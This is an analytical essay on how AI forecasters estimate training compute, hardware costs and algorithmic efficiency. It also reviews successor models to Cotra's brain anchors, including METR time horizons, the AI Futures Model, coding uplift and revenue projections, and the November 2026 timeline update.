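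GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, shows how analysts estimate the cost of a run when the developer hasn't published it. Epoch AI used the cloud method because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the training compute. Part of that evidence was satellite imagery of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 86 million chip-hours and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million, a 4.6-fold range before anyone has chosen a price. (This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since both figures are unlikely to be at the same extreme.)

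The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on computation. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments. A compute-based forecast can leave out experiments because it is based on the cost of the largest run. But if a developer moves its budget from final runs to experiments, it will appear to be slowing down even though its total spending is still rising.

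Past spending is much easier to establish than future spending. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion if investors are disappointed and $1 trillion if they expect AI to automate much of the economy.

### Hardware prices

For hardware, analysts can use published specifications and fairly well-known prices. Epoch AI fits separate trends to the peak speed of leading AI chips, which has grown about 1.4× a year (interval 1.3–1.6×), and to their price, which has grown 1.0× to 1.2× a year. Dividing speed growth by price growth gives an increase of about 1.3× a year in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's previous estimate was 1.4×, and its latest is 1.49× a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years.

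The level of FLOP per dollar is less certain than its trend. An H100 that costs $36,000, loses 36% of its value in a year and runs at 40% utilisation performs 1.2e22 FLOP in that year at a cost of about $13,000, or 9.6e17 FLOP per dollar. The lowest utilisation and highest price in the ranges above give 3.6e17, while the highest utilisation and lowest price give 2.2e18. An error that stays the same from year to year would not affect the growth rate. Utilisation may have improved slightly. Epoch AI found growth of about 1.1× a year across 22 models, with an interval of 1.0× to 1.2×, but left utilisation out of its breakdown of what drives compute growth because the sample and the effect were both so small.

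The estimates can also be checked against each other, because growth in spending multiplied by growth in FLOP per dollar should equal growth in training compute. Growth of 3.5× in spending and 1.49× in FLOP per dollar implies 5.2× in compute, close to the measured 5×. The older hardware figure of 1.3× gives 4.6×, also inside the interval. The check isn't fully independent, since analysts often estimate cost and compute from the same chip counts. If compute has grown 4× to 6× a year and FLOP per dollar 1.3× to 1.5×, spending has grown by roughly 2.7× to 4.6× a year.

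### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer the efficiency of algorithms from the computation that different models needed to reach the same score on a test, so their estimates depend on which test they use. Most tests also don't stay useful long enough to show a trend, because new models reach the top of the scale within a year or two.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by combining many tests into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score is 50% when the two are equal and moves towards 0% or 100% as the gap widens. Because many models took several of the same benchmarks, the fit can compare models that never took the same test.

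They then related capability to training FLOP, F:

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

The slope k is how much capability rises with more computation. The term b covers everything else, including better algorithms and better data. To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To convert that into computation, one divides by k and takes the exponential:

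**exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year**

The uncertainty comes mostly from k, as a rough calculation shows. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential gives the growth in effective compute, and dividing that by the 5× growth in actual compute gives the efficiency gain. With k at 0.168, effective compute grows 26× a year, so efficiency grows about 5×. With the same benchmark scores, efficiency grows about 3× using LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 and about 20× using LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. Researchers estimate efficiency by subtracting the estimated contribution of computation from the total, so any error in that estimate also affects the efficiency figure.

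Ho and colleagues give a range of 1× to 50× a year across the three families. They are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, which is far above the others, but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried other methods:

- Estimating k from all models with known compute, whatever their recipe, gave 2.7× a year. This method is biased towards low efficiency, because later models tend to be both larger and better designed, so computation gets credit for some of the improvement in design.
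- A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, which makes it hard for any regression to tell their effects apart.
- Comparing models within narrow bands of capability gave anything from 2× to 400×. One band gave 400× while another, which overlapped it, gave 10×.

The 400× result comes from fitting a line to very few models, which can produce even stranger figures. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Annualising that difference would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

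### From 3× to 60×

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard estimate before this, 3× a year. It used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. It left out post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples and tasks. It also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result a lot, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

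Work on image-recognition models gave a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online forecasting tool, starts from an estimate of 0.4 OOM a year for vision, or about 2.5×. The user can then multiply this by a factor, which nobody has measured, for how well progress in vision carries over to transformative models.

The highest of the recent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI-risk organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, the author picked out the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to show how quickly the compute fell. The median rate was 16× a year. An average using weights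 the author chose was about 60× a year, meaning that the compute needed halves about every two months.

Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought these figures were too high because newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, or on material that contains the questions, and more of them have had training in reasoning. The author accepted the first two points as limitations but not the third, since an efficiency estimate should include better training methods. That seems right for training, but reasoning models also use more computation when they answer, so part of the gain comes from computation that a training figure leaves out.

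To test something close to the first objection, Ho and colleagues compared capability scores based on benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with scores based on benchmarks they had not. Scores from the publicised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or less than three months of progress, and a gap that size could easily have arisen by chance. This suggests that training for the test doesn't explain most of the fast estimates, although a developer can also train for benchmarks it never mentions.

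Most of the difference between 3× and 60× probably comes from what each study counted. The 2024 study looked at an earlier period and only at pre-training. MIRI included post-training during the years when it improved fastest, and it measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied with about 3% of the training compute. The first developer to train a transformative model won't have a better one to copy, so a catch-up rate probably overstates the gain that a compute-based forecast should use.

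| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, simple regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| MIRI, median and weighted average | 16× and 60× | |
| MIRI, overall expectation for the next year | 20× | 2–200× |
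| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |

The interval for the 2024 study comes from a later recalculation with more data. The last row is a guess by one of the researchers behind that study, who says it could change depending on "what I had for breakfast that morning".

He also points out that a rate of 10× a year would be strange. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the difference comes from better training data, which developers now spend billions of dollars on. If so, some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from spending on data, which a figure for computation alone leaves out.

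The other likely explanation is that some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. According to the *Least understood driver* article, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

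This is a problem for Cotra's formula, in which each trend grows separately. If efficiency gains depend on scale, some of the measured growth in efficiency happened because runs got bigger. An analyst who projects slower spending growth should then project slower efficiency gains too, because extending the old rate would overstate effective compute. The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is still limited, since the experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP and the results beyond that are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

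### What developers no longer publish

All of these methods require an estimate of how much computation a model used, and developers publish less about this than they used to. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models released in 2023, of which only 44 had a training compute estimate. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no comparable public estimate. If compute had kept growing 5× a year, the largest run by October 2026 would be nearly 4e27 FLOP, but no one could tell this apart from no growth using the public record alone.

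A change in how developers train models makes the missing figures harder to guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, although it came out later and was better at many tasks, including coding. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI publication Transformer, reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

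Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found a way to get much more out of post-training, using a form of reinforcement learning in which a model works through problems step by step and is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training computation. In its illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Tripling post-training then cost far less than tripling pre-training and improved performance at least as much.

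OpenAI used a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because applying the new methods to a model that large would have taken more experiments, data and time, and competitors were already ahead of it in coding. Epoch AI thinks total development compute still rose, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computation grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing about 5× a year. A forecaster who follows the best models would see compute growth slow sharply and efficiency rise sharply, while one who follows the largest runs would see the old compute trend continue, with the extra compute apparently improving models very little.

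Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. If post-training kept growing at an estimated tenfold every four months, it would soon take up a large share of the budget, and developers would have to increase the total again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but there is no public estimate of its compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

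Even if OpenAI gave a full account, analysts would still have to decide what to include in the total. If a large model generates the practice problems used to train a smaller one, the large model's training could count too. If analysts leave it out, the small model looks extremely efficient. Researchers also can't estimate a trend in post-training efficiency, because there is very little public data on post-training compute. The best-known figure, 3× a year from the AI company Anthropic, is an informal estimate given without reasoning.

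### What more data has done to the intervals

Epoch AI's estimate of training compute growth for notable models is precise and has changed little as data has accumulated. In 2022 the estimate was about 4× a year. By 2024 Epoch had three times as many compute estimates, and the rate was 4.1×, with an interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. The precision comes from the long record, since the models released after the 2022 analysis yield 4.4× on their own, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×. The choice of which models to count still moves the result by roughly 1× a year in either direction, and the interval for recent years will widen if developers keep withholding figures.

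Spending and FLOP per dollar can be measured nearly as precisely. The three estimates of growth in FLOP per dollar range from 1.3× to 1.49× a year, a difference of only 0.06 OOM. Most of the remaining uncertainty is due to a lack of disclosure. Each company knows what it paid for its chips and how busy they were, and could resolve most of the disagreement about a run by publishing two or three numbers.

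For efficiency, more data has so far widened the intervals. In May 2025, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* put existing estimates at 1.8× to 5.3× a year. After the studies from late 2025, *The least understood driver of AI progress* put the range at 1.1× to 300×. When researchers updated the data behind the 2024 study, its central estimate stayed at 3×, but the top of its interval rose to 64×. The interval of 2× to 50× around the 10× guess is about eight times as wide on a logarithmic scale as the interval for training compute, even though it is an 80% interval and the training compute interval is a 90% one.

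Some of this widening is an improvement, because the early intervals left out uncertainty about the method and were probably too narrow. But the new data hasn't brought the methods into agreement. Ho and colleagues added a fourth family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its k was 0.15, between the two LLaMA results that already disagreed, and its efficiency gain was 8× a year.

I think efficiency is measurable in a narrower sense than spending and hardware prices. Researchers can measure it well for a particular test at a particular scale by training models with old and new methods side by side, which avoids guessing how much computation contributed. Simple comparisons also show efficiency growing severalfold each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Such results are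 hard to extend to larger runs. Gundlach's largest experiments were about 500 million times smaller than Grok 4's run, and repeating them at that size would cost as much as a frontier run.

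## What did later forecasts keep, and what replaced the brain anchors?

Most later forecasters kept Cotra's way of projecting effective compute and updated its data. To estimate how much effective compute TAI takes, they have tried replacing the brain anchors with scaling laws for language models, tests of coding ability, measures of how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue.

The later forecasts give dates for different events. Some are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do almost any mental task. Others are for narrower milestones, such as the full automation of coding, which would probably come before TAI.

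### Adding automated research to the anchors

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published his takeoff model in 2023. In Cotra's forecast, algorithms improve on a fixed schedule until TAI arrives. Davidson instead expected AI to take over part of AI research before it could do all of it, which would speed up progress in the meantime.

Tom Davidson took the training requirement from the brain, as Cotra did, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He then divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and added a second quantity, the gap in effective compute between a model that can automate 20% of the tasks and one that can automate all of them. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can automate 20% of the tasks at 1e32 FLOP, and the share rises with more compute.

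The model is a feedback loop. The share of tasks that AI can do and the compute for experiments and AI workers determine how much research gets done. That research improves software efficiency, but each further doubling takes more research than the last because the easiest ideas are found first. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Better efficiency and larger training runs raise effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks.

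If the requirement is fixed, a wider gap makes the forecast date earlier, because researchers get help from AI sooner. In 2023 nobody had measured either the gap or the requirement. But developers will reach the 20% mark first, so they could in principle observe that end of the gap before reaching the other. Cotra's requirement gives no such early signal.

With Davidson's own settings, the model projected AGI in about 2040, ten years before Cotra's median. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and a re-run with newer data projects AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

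Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI and the wider economy, uses the same kind of requirement and the same feedback from automation. But in GATE, investors put money into compute according to what automation will earn them, so past spending sets only the starting point and the model calculates the spending after that. At its median settings, GATE gives AGI in 2034. Both models improved the account of how effective compute grows but kept the anchors' training requirement.

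### A finish line from scaling laws

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the direct approach, which estimates the training requirement from language models themselves. It starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts human text. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. The excess above that minimum measures how much the model's text differs from human text.

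The excess also has a second meaning, which makes the method work. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a passage and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The excess loss is the average amount of evidence the judge gains from each token of human text. So:

**tokens the judge needs ≈ evidence required ÷ excess loss per token**

A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs about 2.2 units of evidence, the natural logarithm of 9. The excess comes from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

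**loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

The first term is the floor, and the other two are the excess. If a developer splits 1e24 FLOP optimally between parameters and data, the excess is about 0.22 per token, and the ideal judge needs only ten tokens. Using a hundred times more computation roughly halves the excess.

Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if a model writes scientific papers that the judge can't tell from human ones, it can do the intellectual work that goes into a paper, so the computation used to train it is enough for that work. That amount is an upper bound, since a model might do good science without imitating details of human text such as spelling mistakes.

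For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the excess must fall to 0.00022, which takes about 4e43 FLOP under the scaling law, more than Cotra's evolution anchor. But if a human reader needs fifty times as much text as an ideal judge to reach the same confidence, the requirement falls to about 3e32 FLOP. On the growth path in the worked example for Cotra's forecast, adjusted for two years of better algorithms, effective compute passes that level around 2039.

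Fifty is an illustrative figure, and each tenfold change in how much text the human reader needs moves the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. A tenfold change in the length of the text, which the user also has to choose, has the same effect. Epoch AI's online version of the method lets users set such inputs, so the date it forecasts depends on their settings.

The scaling law also has to hold far beyond the range in which researchers tested it. Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP to train, so 3e32 FLOP is nearly nine orders of magnitude more. At 3e32 FLOP, the predicted loss is about 0.011 above the floor of 1.69, a gap smaller than a 1% error in the floor. Even if the law holds, a model that can write a convincing paper may not be able to run the experiments in it. Researchers can at least refit a scaling law as training runs grow, which they can't do for estimates of nematode computation,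 but the direct approach still replaces one very uncertain requirement with another.

### Task length by the calendar

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures, with human time on a logarithmic scale. The system's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

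The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters can extrapolate it by calendar date without estimating training compute, hardware prices or efficiency. METR concluded in a 2025 paper that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month, provided that the trend continued and the results held for real work.

To get a date for automated coding from the trend line, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon is long enough. The illustrative table starts from an 80% horizon of 4 hours in March 2026, about what METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. One column uses the four-month doubling time of recent years, and the other uses the 196-day doubling time that METR measured over the whole record since 2019.

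| 80% horizon that counts as enough | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | End of 2027 | Early 2029 |
| One working year | Early 2029 | Start of 2031 |
| Three working years | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |
| A hundred working years | Mid-2031 | Mid-2034 |

Raising the required time horizon from one month to a hundred years, a factor of 1,200, delays the forecast date by between three and a half and five and a half years. In Cotra's forecast, raising the training requirement by a similar factor delays the date by about eight years, and by more once spending reaches its cap. Forecasters who use horizons can therefore be very wrong about the required horizon and still get a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as horizons keep growing exponentially at the same rate.

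### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project expected that straight line to bend. Limits on chip production or investment could slow compute growth, and automated research could speed up software progress. To account for both, its December 2025 model relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff.

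1. Estimate the leading developer's effective compute so far, and project it from the likely growth of training compute, experiment compute and the human workforce.
2. Work out how much extra effective compute each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has taken.
3. Choose the horizon that an automated coder would have.
4. Count the doublings from the present horizon to that one and convert them into OOMs of effective compute. This gives the requirement.
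5. Run the projection until it reaches the requirement, with AI speeding up research on the way, and repeat it many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates.

Going from 4 hours to a working year takes about nine doublings. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15×, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year. At one doubling every four months, each doubling takes 0.39 OOMs of effective compute, and nine take 3.5 OOMs. If efficiency instead grows 10× a year, nine doublings take 5.1 OOMs.

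These requirements differ by a factor of nearly 40, yet both put the finish three years away, because a higher estimate of efficiency growth raises both the requirement and the speed of approach. The disagreement affects the date only if growth changes. If training compute slowed from 5× to 2× a year, the finish would be about 4.5 years away with the low efficiency estimate and 3.9 with the high one. A large practical advantage of measuring the distance from current AI is that the wide range of efficiency estimates affects the date much less than in a forecast that fixes the requirement from outside.

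The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes benchmark trends as better evidence about the training requirement than comparisons with the brain. Benchmarks place existing models on a continuous scale that supposedly extends to the capability being forecast, which Cotra's comparisons with bees and mice could not provide. According to the same post, data supports only some of the model's parameter values, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

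The most important guess is that each doubling of the horizon should, on average, take less effective compute than the one before, which the project calls superexponential growth. It infers this from its argument that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which means the horizon must reach infinity at some date.

A small change in this assumption has a big effect. Suppose effective compute grows steadily, the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Nine doublings then take about two years instead of three, and infinitely many take 40 months. The forecast then depends heavily on the 10% figure and hardly at all on the choice between one working year and a hundred.

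METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the one parameter that controls this acceleration could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, though METR's researcher wouldn't endorse that much sensitivity. The note's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

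### The dispute over the earlier models

An earlier form of the acceleration had already drawn criticism. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with timeline models whose median settings gave a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. A superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. In June 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long analysis of those models.

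One of titotal's main objections was to the superexponential version, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. This curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. In the illustration above, a system that started with a horizon of 4 seconds, 3,600 times shorter than the 4 hours used there, would reach a working year only 11 months later. Titotal also argued that METR's historical data did not support the curve, and that the models' complexity made the result look better founded than it was.

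Eli Lifland, who led the work on those timeline models, acknowledged some of the errors titotal found but kept the view that growth should be superexponential. The theoretical argument for that view is reasonable, but it implies only that the curve must eventually bend upwards. That bend could start at horizons of a week or a thousand years, so titotal's objection to the particular curve still stands.

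The project later found larger faults elsewhere in the models. They had assumed that software progress never got harder, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. The December 2025 model corrected both faults and forecast a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. The project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from automation, and about one each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in compute and labour, and the inclusion of experiment compute. METR published new results in the eight months between the two models, but the project says its own modelling changes affected its views more.

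The new model keeps the superexponential curve as the default but lets users choose another shape. With Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, switching to an exponential trend moved the forecast for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. With the recent four-month doubling time as well, the forecast was 2030.

He was also openly unsure what horizon to require, asking after the December model, "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" In April 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his requirement from three years to one, though no experiment had shown that a one-year horizon is enough. The update also shortened the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, and his median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months on an exponential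 trend, so the new requirement explains less than half of the shift.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group had come to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the threshold.

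Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading developers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20× for an automated coder. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19:

**log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028**

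Replacing 20× with 32×, the figure from the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters more. METR measured an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2× in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4×. With the other settings unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2× gives a date of May 2029, and 4× gives September 2027.

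The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

The uplift method still involves a lot of judgement, but mostly about the present. This is an improvement because better experiments could settle how much AI speeds up programmers today, which was never possible for Cotra's horizon length. But estimates still range from 1.04× to 4×, so most of that improvement has yet to happen.

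In the full model, the forecaster sets the present uplift and how fast it is rising. The model then uses a formula for how AI systems and people share coding work to calculate how much effective compute AI would need to do all of it. The forecaster therefore no longer names the capability level at which coding becomes fully automatic.

The other method uses revenue, and its simplest version extrapolates revenue over time alone. In December 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1× a year. At that rate it reaches $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output, around the end of 2031. A $10 trillion threshold brings the date forward by only 1.6 years. But every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually slowed down, and nobody knows how much revenue AGI would bring.

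The August version links revenue to AI ability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The forecaster extends that relationship to guess a company's revenue when it first has an automated coder. A slowdown in compute can therefore slow forecast revenue too. The method leaves out other influences on revenue, such as how much compute a company devotes to customers and what margin it earns on them.

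Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods, based on horizon, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for confidence, since he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. But he chose all of them himself, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views.

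The three forecasters' median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was 2070, even though they used the same model and had the same evidence.

As a further check, Kokotajlo compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later update raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This method takes its milestone from the scenario, so it can correct the speed of the original forecast but can't test whether the milestone was in the right place.

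### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the project moved its dates again. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3× to 3×. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

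Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7×. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had a probability below 4%. All of the forecasters in the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

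They reached this in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's record of how much research is done by AI gives late 2027.

They also filtered the AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7× in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is the same operation as removing low training requirements from Cotra's distribution after a large run fails, except that here the evidence brings the date closer.

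The filtered date deserves less weight than the simple projections. When a model assigned only a few percent probability to what actually happened, its structure may be wrong, and filtering its simulations doesn't change that structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and came to no firm conclusion.

The evidence behind the update is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the estimate measures progress by scores on well-specified tests. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much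 of the acceleration. This finding bears directly on the 80%, which METR offered as a guess.

Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the date should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier statements should already have changed people's forecasts, and that some people are now overreacting.

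| Method | Trend data reused | Source of the finish line | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Spending, FLOP per dollar, efficiency | Brain-based requirement, plus a guessed gap between 20% and 100% automation | AGI about 2040 |
| GATE (2025) | FLOP per dollar, efficiency; starting level of spending | Brain-based requirement | AGI 2034 |
| Direct approach (2023) | Spending, FLOP per dollar, efficiency | Scaling law, plus a guess about human readers | Depends on settings; about 2039 in the example above |
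| METR's horizon by calendar date (2025) | None | A chosen task length | Month-long software tasks by 2030 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Training compute, efficiency | METR's trend, plus a guessed horizon | Automated coder about 2030 (Kokotajlo) |
| Revenue by calendar date (December 2025) | None | Revenue near the size of the world economy | End of 2031 |
| Simple uplift model (August 2026) | None | A guessed uplift of 20× | Automated coder May 2028 (Kokotajlo) |
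| AI Futures Model with three finish lines (August 2026) | Training compute, efficiency | Horizon, uplift and revenue, weighted by each forecaster | Automated coder November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures update (November 2026) | Training compute, efficiency, in the filtered model | Several projections, plus METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

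### The limits of the time horizon

Every horizon forecasters have proposed for an automated coder is far longer than any METR has measured. In May 2026 METR estimated Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. A working year is seven doublings longer than 16 hours. If growth became superexponential at horizons of weeks, METR could not have detected it with those tasks.

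Longer tasks cost much more because METR has to build them and pay people to complete them, so Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would give up by 2027. He also pointed out that the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that METR's curve-fitting can lower a system's horizon when the system gets better at some tasks. He did not expect either problem to make a big difference.

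METR has since tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new evaluation in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

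This affects the required horizon more than the trend. Developers train models heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so the horizon could reach a year on such tasks while people still choose the research directions. The AI Futures Model allows for this by treating research taste as a separate skill, but it has far less data on taste than on coding.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Ramez Naam compares horizon estimates with records of real work inside two developers. After adjusting for badly specified tasks, he finds that AI has an 80% success rate on research tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

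If the gap stayed at 33 times, a forecaster could correct for it by raising the required horizon by five doublings, which would add about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. If so, the trend overstates how quickly AI is improving at real work, and no choice of required horizon would correct that.

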